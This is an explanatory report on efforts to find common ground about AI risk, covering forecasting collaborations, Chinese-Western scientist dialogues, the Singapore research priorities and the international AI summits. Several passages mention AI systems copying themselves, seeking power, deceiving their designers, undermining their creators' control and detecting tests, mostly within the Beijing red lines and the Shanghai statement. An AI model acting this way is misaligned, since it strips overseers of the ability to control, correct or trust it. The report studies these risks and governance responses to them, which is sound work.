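At the end of the project, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants could explain that killing every human is hard and that the case for AI doing so much damage rests mostly on theory. Sceptics could explain that AI is improving quickly and that nobody knows how to make it reliably safe. This is good evidence that the groups understood each other, but it doesn't prove that their understanding improved, because nobody took a comparable measurement at the start. The researchers also compared the lists themselves and did not ask participants whether they felt understood. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that survival would require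 many things to go right.

The omission matters because one concerned participant traced much of the dispute to this point. Sceptics tended to list the steps needed for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to do the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If extinction needs four independent steps, each with a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. If survival needs four independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 34%. Both calculations are correct, and no fact about today's AI shows which one to start from.

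The groups also trusted different people and different kinds of evidence. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. Participants could also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Ten said that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year would make them more worried, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

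Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in human wellbeing, the median sceptic put the chance at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. The concerned participants placed most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics placed most of it later.

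The single percentages may also exaggerate the gap between the camps. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's think tank CSET, gives the example of a die that definitely has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star might reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asked how possible a star is might answer 4/6. A sceptic who reports only what the evidence supports and a worrier who reports what it cannot exclude could likewise give very different numbers while knowing the same things. Several sceptics considered even their own low estimates alarming. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

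The sceptics in this project spent weeks on the arguments and remained unconvinced, which complicates a finding from Field's survey of AI experts. In that survey, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. At least part of this pattern is more likely to exist because people who already worry about AI read about its dangers than because reading about them makes people worry.

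It is unclear how far the 2023 result applies to other groups. The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and they worked entirely online. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether fewer people, meeting in person over a longer period, would have done better. The forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants considered a future in which AI had caused two escalating disasters by 2030, their median estimate of existential risk was 37% after ten minutes of thought and 17% after an hour.

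Other adversarial collaborations have had similar results, even with new experiments to discuss. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. (Tetlock also worked on the AI study.) About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough.

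Even so, most had encountered little or no personal conflict, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of those had reservations. They mainly advised choosing adversaries carefully, appointing a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and writing down predictions beforehand. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had produced a publication or was close to one, and scholars who had given up on a collaboration did not respond.

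### What has happened to the cruxes since 2023

Most of the cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but one already has. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with AI in November 2026. The median sceptic had given such a success a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics made the better forecast. But the result does little to settle the dispute between the two groups. The sceptics had said that a success would leave their median estimate of the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group had said it would leave theirs at 20%, slightly lower than if AI had failed.

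The question about METR still seems open. In October 2026, METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR would hardly have written this if it had already found that those models could spread and resist shutdown in the wild.

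Both camps have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI had since achieved.

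The sceptics already expected very capable AI this century and mainly doubted that it would have the motive or ability to kill everyone, so it does not follow that they now consider AI more dangerous. Someone would have to ask the same 22 people the same question again to learn whether the sceptics have changed their minds.

### What two opposing camps agreed on in 2025

The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, expect AI to bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did.

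Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET in July 2025, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a text about what they had in common, and all six revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

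Five of the eleven points the authors agreed on are broadly forecasts. They expect AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, as well as the best humans but faster and cheaper. They agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, the result would not be normal. They expect AI to match human experts soon on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But they think it may still fail in 2029 at errands such as booking a flight, and that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. They also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

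The other six points concern safety and policy. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. Today's AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. Developers should be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them. Governments need their own experts to follow the industry. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. If a company's AI began improving itself rapidly in secret, the result could be catastrophic.

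AI has advanced on benchmarks at least as fast as the authors expected. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on the leading ones by 2027 or 2028, including all three versions of the reasoning test ARC-AGI. When the third version came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. The authors had in mind a single system that needs no tuning for each task, so their forecast has not quite come true for this test.

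Their forecast of gradual economic change has also held up so far. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of American employees used AI daily at work in the third quarter of the year. The authors also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up the research as a whole only moderately, because the other parts would hold it back. The evidence on this is mixed. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

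One shared forecast, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A defender of the forecast could dispute the word "independently", because mathematics needs no laboratory and people often still choose the problems, but the proofs came more than two years before the forecast's date.

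The mathematical results fit the expectations behind *AI 2027* better, while the slow spread through workplaces fits *AI as Normal Technology* better, so this evidence doesn't decide between the two camps. They disagree about how much a high test score reveals about AI's ability to do real jobs. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. The other camp had already moved a little towards them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* came out, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint essay. The dates changed because of intervening events and improvements to their model.

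### From forecasts to shared aims

In a March 2026 RAND paper, Predd and colleagues looked for common ground in what people want to preserve. They argued that humanity can benefit from AI only if people retain meaningful control over their lives alongside it and relations between rival powers are stable enough to build the institutions this requires. They also saw a shared interest between the United States and China in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

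Like the joint essay, this lets people discuss precautions without first agreeing on how likely disaster is, so it could be a useful starting point for those who never will agree. It is weaker as a basis for agreement between governments. Each may well consider the other's lead in AI the greatest threat to its self-determination, and the shared aim would then give it a reason to race.

The joint essay did better on the five outcomes than the longer, more rigorous 2023 project, mainly because its authors set out to write something together.

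| Outcome | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Joint essay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Good, though the researchers judged it and not the participants | Good: both sides approved the wording |
| Change of belief | Very little, and mostly because of outside news | Not measured |
| Joint text | None by the two groups, though participants commented on the findings | Yes, with eleven agreed points |
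| Commitment by a named party | None | None, beyond a stated plan to develop further tests together |
| Changed conduct | No evidence | No evidence beyond the authors' continued work together |

AI companies and governments would have to carry out most of the essay's recommendations, but they did not sign it. The essay can show legislators that people with very different expectations favour outside audits and whistleblower protection. That removes disagreement between the camps as an excuse for doing nothing, but it gives a company that objects to the cost of an audit no new reason to accept one.

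## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together in small private meetings, much as Pugwash did for nuclear physicists. After each of the five meetings so far, participants have published a joint statement on how governments and companies should control dangerous AI. Several of the same scientists guide work on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities first published in 2025. It concentrates on safety research, including work that rivals could share, and proposes no limits on AI.

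### Five meetings in three years

Two of the four founders, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The others are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

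Nineteen people signed the first statement and 32 signed the fourth. Most signatories are academics, but some work for AI developers or have ties to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The Shanghai signatories also included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that helps set technical standards.

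| Meeting | Main worry | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse now, and loss of control in the coming decades | Register powerful models, audit developers, shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Five red lines, enforced through national rules and access to markets |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments are unprepared and cannot check safety claims | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
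| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive the people who build them | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that others can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals and terrorists | Testing before release, restricted access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

### The Beijing red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that the parties say no AI system should have or show. At the Oxford meeting, held at the Ditchley Park country house, the scientists asked governments to define such lines but did not propose any themselves. They did say what should follow a breach: the immediate shutdown of the system and every copy of it, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Five months later in Beijing they agreed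 on five lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems that are as capable or more so.
- It must not act to gain undue power and influence.
- It must not greatly increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
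- It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The ban on power seeking covers a system's behaviour, while most of the others cover its abilities. Regulators can test for an ability before release, whereas bad behaviour may only appear afterwards. But banning an ability is awkward, because an AI that can find weaknesses in a network to repair them can usually also exploit them. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" would also need precise definitions before anyone could enforce the lines. The signatories recognised this and called for ways to measure each line before any system came close to it.

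They also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Each government would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability and adopt requirements that match those of other countries. An international audit would check the national rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross a line. They would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a demand first made at Oxford.

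The threat of losing market access might persuade a small country that hopes to export AI. It is less likely to work on the United States or China, because other countries would have to cut themselves off from one of their main suppliers.

### The Venice safety framework

In Venice the scientists considered how a government could tell whether a system was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a process that would start with "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability suggesting that a model might be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing.

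The developer of a model above these thresholds would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Before release, independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. States could also forbid further training or release until outside experts had approved the safety case. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

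Engineers in other safety-critical industries write safety cases, but they can draw on known failure rates for parts such as valves and pumps. Nobody has such figures for an AI system's tendency to deceive, and the signatories admitted that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist. Applied strictly, the framework would therefore stop the release of any model above the thresholds until researchers had made substantial progress.

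The scientists also asked national AI safety authorities to agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies. They wanted new funds for research on verification, such as tamper-proof software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. These tools might eventually let one state check another's claims about the models it was training.

The size of the funds seems to have been debated. In *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists ask for "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. But the text that Nathan Gardels reprinted in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for the magazine of the institute that hosted the meeting, still has the target of a third. Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about the risks. That is partly fair, although the signatories did refer to the Beijing list.

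### From loss of control to common enemies

At earlier meetings the scientists had mostly described loss of control as a future danger. In Shanghai they said that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to the Chinese web portal NetEase, they asked for outside tests before release, a way to switch a model off at any time and a permanent global oversight body.

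The declaration from the London meeting, published in full by Tsinghua University, took a different direction, with no red lines and no proposal for a global enforcement body. The scientists warned that within a year, people with very little expertise would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states have had, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They wanted leading countries to develop their own capacity to test AI for dangerous abilities and to share information about threats. They also asked for some binding measures, including compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and a "legal compact" between governments and developers on which cyber abilities should trigger testing and a delayed release.

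These requests are easier for rival governments to accept because terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, and neither country would have to give up its own AI programme to stop them. But the London measures would do less about the dangers that governments and large companies create. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, came up in London only as a warning about what might follow.

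By then it was already unclear whether some of the Beijing red lines had been crossed. The London signatories wrote that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported the misuse of one of its models in a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. Whether the incident crossed the red line on cyberattacks depends on the meaning of "autonomously" and "serious", and no institution has the authority to decide.

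### How far the proposals travelled

The scientists have had good access to Chinese officials. The day after they agreed on the red lines in Beijing, they presented them to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials reportedly "expressed enthusiasm", though this may have been the usual politeness of hosts. In July 2025 Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has signed three of the statements, met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. The official summary does not list the risks they discussed, according to the newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. In their accounts of the first four meetings, the organisers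 report no comparable session with senior American officials.

Some of the same ideas later appeared in Chinese official documents. Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards body, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which lists AI copying itself and seeking external power among possible future risks. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute.

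Officials could have learned about self-copying and power-seeking AI elsewhere, because AI safety researchers had discussed both for years. MIRI traces China's interest in international AI governance back to at least 2017. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers named AI replicating itself without explicit human approval as a possible severe risk. The Beijing scientists had used similar words two months earlier, but it is again uncertain whether they influenced the ministers, because METR and others were already testing models for this ability.

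Two scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory helped host the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. That month, the laboratory and Concordia AI also published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception, among other things. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against the framework.

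The laboratory may also have influenced the Venice statement. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow warning lines as well as red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice scientists called for early-warning thresholds. Some Western companies already had similar policies, and the Venice signatories said they were building on these.

Chinese companies have done less. By July 2025, 22 of them had signed voluntary safety commitments promoted by CAICT. Concordia AI notes that the commitments do not define the most advanced risks and that the companies give fairly generic descriptions of how they follow the commitments.

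No government has made access to its market depend on the Beijing red lines. According to MIRI, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, a limit that was not on the Beijing list. A later campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. In October about 400 researchers were still asking for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

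### A list of research instead of limits

The dialogues may have influenced the Singapore Consensus. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, signed the Venice statement, which called for AI safety to be an area of scientific cooperation separate from the wider rivalry between states. Seven months later, Singapore hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) describes the aim as finding technical research that people broadly agree is valuable, despite their disputes about how to keep AI safe.

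The 2026 edition began with proposals from other lists of research priorities and from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chairs and 29 governments support. The writers sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending the conference, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments to find points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. They contributed as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers.

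Casper and Mindermann use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research or information on which competitors can cooperate at little risk to themselves and to everyone's benefit. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash harms confidence in flying generally. In AI, Casper and Mindermann include some verification methods, standards for managing risk, and thresholds for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. They recognise that sensitive intellectual property may have to stay private.

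This test is harder to apply than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The writers say that doubts about reliability are holding back the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that solved this problem would therefore sell more agents, and might well prefer to keep its method secret. States face a similar difficulty, because an intelligence agency can use a good test of a model's ability to attack computer networks to choose which model to use.

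The 2025 edition covered research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the writers added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents convinced them that prevention was not enough. Work on resilience includes faster repair of software weaknesses, shared reporting of incidents and screening of DNA orders. The writers also gave more attention to models that detect when someone is testing them, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

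The 2026 edition also includes red lines, but treats them as a research problem. It calls for scientists to work out how to define clear lines for loss of control that people can apply in practice, which the Beijing scientists had not done.

### Preaching to the converted

One objection to IDAIS is that its organisers invite people who already agree, so a different guest list might have produced less agreement. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were all well known for warning about AI before the Beijing meeting. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but has long dismissed their fears, signed none of the first four statements. According to the lists published by IDAIS, 21 of the 32 Shanghai signatories had signed at least one earlier statement. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took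 part in Beijing, remarked on how much the scientists there agreed.

A broader forum in Athens in 2025 had more trouble agreeing. More than 140 participants discussed seven areas for red lines, including children's safety, human rights and autonomous weapons as well as loss of control. They did not fully agree on the specific lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

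Defenders of the dialogues can reply that they were meant to bridge the divide between countries, not the one between worriers and sceptics. In 2023 an American official could reasonably have wondered whether respected Chinese scientists took loss of control seriously, or whether Chinese talk of safety was only meant to slow American companies down. The Oxford statement was useful evidence because Yao and Zhang signed its claim that AI may threaten humanity's existence. If Chinese participants need official permission to attend, as Founders Pledge reports of similar dialogues, their signatures also suggest that the Chinese government did not object to them saying so.

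This reply works well for the first two statements but less well for the later ones. Once governments know that prominent scientists on both sides are worried, they learn little about opinion in either country from another statement by much the same group. A later statement can still contribute new proposals, as the Venice statement did. But neither government can assume that the signatories speak for most scientists in their own countries, let alone for the officials who run the other side's AI programme.

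The Singapore Consensus is less open to this objection because it involves far more companies and asks less of them. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can still want better tests for cyberattacks. Even so, eight of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee, including all four IDAIS founders, had signed at least one IDAIS statement.

| Outcome | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Singapore Consensus |
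|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Probably good, since both sides approved detailed texts in two languages | Some, through repeated comments on a shared draft |
| Change of belief | Not measured, and many participants were already worried | Not measured |
| Joint text | Five statements | Two editions, with contributors who do not speak for their employers |
| Commitment by a named party | None by a government | None |
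| Changed conduct | Possibly the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests | No clear evidence that funders or developers changed their spending |

Research priorities are easier to agree on than limits, but research can help only where the problem is a lack of knowledge. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

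## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Since November 2023, governments have held four international AI summits, attended by ministers, company heads and researchers. Ministers and chief executives can promise action at these summits, while Chinese and Western scientists could only give advice in their joint statements. The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host chooses the guests, agenda and name.

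| Summit | Hosts | Who signed the main texts | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | None among those attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 58 countries at first, with the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
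| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 86 countries and two international organisations | No leading AI power |

### A Chinese signature at Bletchley Park

The British government called the first summit to win agreement that "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, could be dangerous. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London, though on the ethical use of AI, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They also point out that Britain lacks America's influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Convening other governments was one of the few ways Britain could affect rules outside its borders.

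Prime Minister Rishi Sunak kept the guest list short but included China, over objections from members of his own party. He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China sent a vice minister of science and technology. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It also mentioned bias and privacy, but the summit focused mainly on frontier risks. More than 100 civil society groups and experts complained in an open letter that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

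The declaration set no limits on anyone. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of companies and allied governments, without China, and they agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the companies had not yet given British testers access to models before release. But by the end of 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

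The two governments announced these institutes around the time of the summit, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, count them among its early achievements. The British one grew out of a taskforce that Sunak had set up months earlier, so it would probably have existed without the summit, but the summit gave it foreign partners and a public agreement to cite when it asked companies for access.

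### A smaller circle in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in two parts, a video meeting of leaders on 21 May 2024 and a meeting of ministers in Seoul the next day. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The signatories were the G7 countries, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and the EU.

China did not take part in the leaders' session. It sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not sign the resulting statement. The format may partly explain this, since the leaders' group consisted of the United States and its close partners. They promised to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", wording Beijing was unlikely to welcome. Whatever the reason, the summit series lost its main diplomatic achievement within seven months.

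The Seoul summit had more success with companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original sixteen included Zhipu AI of Beijing, although the Chinese government did not sign the summit's texts. Every company agreed to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit.

Governments also agreed to use the Paris summit to settle on risk thresholds that would require an international response, but Paris "went the other way", according to TVC News.

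### Two refusals in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron chaired the AI Action Summit with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and participants came from more than 100 countries. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the hosts used "action" to mean adoption. Macron wanted to show that AI was an opportunity and that France could attract it, and he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment around the time of the summit.

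RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The host sidelined the scientists who had just completed an international report on AI risks. It also gave companies no slot to present the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and did not ask whether they had met the deadline. RUSI, a British defence think tank, plainly disapproves, but the omissions are matters of fact.

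The Paris summit's final statement called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A passage quoted by ThePrint puts safety first in a long list that also includes sustainable development, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the signatories also warned against "market concentration", and the summit launched an observatory for AI's energy use. China signed, and its vice premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries.

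The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for very different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned foreign governments against tightening rules on American companies. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. A spokesperson also said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill.

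Many observers suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to the new American administration. A British minister denied this, eWeek reported, but the same article noted that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had stayed away from Paris and that his government's AI plan barely mentioned safety. The official explanation also has some support, since the Paris text said little about security and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit. Both motives could have played a part.

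Critics who wanted stronger rules were just as unhappy. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Deccan Herald that governments should have turned the voluntary promises from the first two summits into requirements to test new systems and share the results.

### Nearly everyone signs in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. The Indian government wanted to spread the benefits of AI and the means of building it, including computing power, data and skills. It organised the work under seven themes, one of which was "safe and trusted AI".

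The New Delhi Declaration introduced a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, along with platforms for sharing tools and examples of successful use. Its signatories described secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for public trust and economic benefit, but did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophe. The United States, China and Britain all signed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley.

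This broad support was easy to win because everything in the declaration was voluntary, an example of what the political scientist Arild Underdal called the law of the least ambitious programme. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could still support the declaration because it created no such governance.

Leading American companies and several Indian developers also promised to publish aggregated information on how people use AI, and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. The testing could be useful, because a model that gives sound medical advice in English but bad advice in Hindi is a safety problem. But neither promise followed up on the thresholds for severe risk that companies had agreed in Seoul to set.

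### Why the texts moved from catastrophe to access

The summits' wording began to change in Seoul, in a declaration that only ten rich countries and the EU signed. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia had already signed the Bletchley warning. Growth in attendance therefore may not fully explain the change, although poorer countries have good reason to worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. According to Brookings, the "AI divide" had its own plenary session at the United Nations meeting of July 2026.

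Changes of government came too late to start the shift. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and President Trump took office in January 2025. Macron had already announced a summit on "action" in May 2024, and his officials planned sessions on work and culture while President Biden was still in office. The change of administration in Washington explains the US refusal to sign the Paris text much better than it explains the text's contents. It may have influenced the New Delhi summit more, where the emphasis on voluntary measures suited the Americans.

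The hosts' priorities best fit the timing of the changes in the agenda. Britain had built a team to work on frontier risks and wanted to discuss them. South Korea added innovation, France investment and culture, and India development. Velasco and colleagues, writing just before the Paris summit, warned that the series depended heavily on its hosts and that later hosts might lack the early ones' expertise in AI safety. The hosts' priorities also partly explain attendance, because a host that wants to discuss access will invite more countries.

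Even so, a host's priorities can change quickly. In February 2025 the French organisers played down what they called "exaggerated anxieties" about AI. In November 2026 Macron warned of "real risks to our collective security" and gathered signatures for a text that mentions loss of control. He was president on both occasions, but AI had become far more capable in between.

### What companies did with their Seoul promises

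A safety framework is a company's plan for dealing with severe risks from its own models. In it, the company lists dangerous abilities to watch for, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them. The company then sets thresholds and specifies the safeguards a model must have once it reaches one. In Seoul the companies also agreed that if no safeguards could keep the risk below their thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

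METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

| Position in March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Not on METR's list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

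The deadline seems to have had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks within about a week of the opening in Paris. xAI released a draft on the opening day and promised a final version within three months, but delivered it in August, three months late. The eight signatories without a framework included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, France's best-known AI company.

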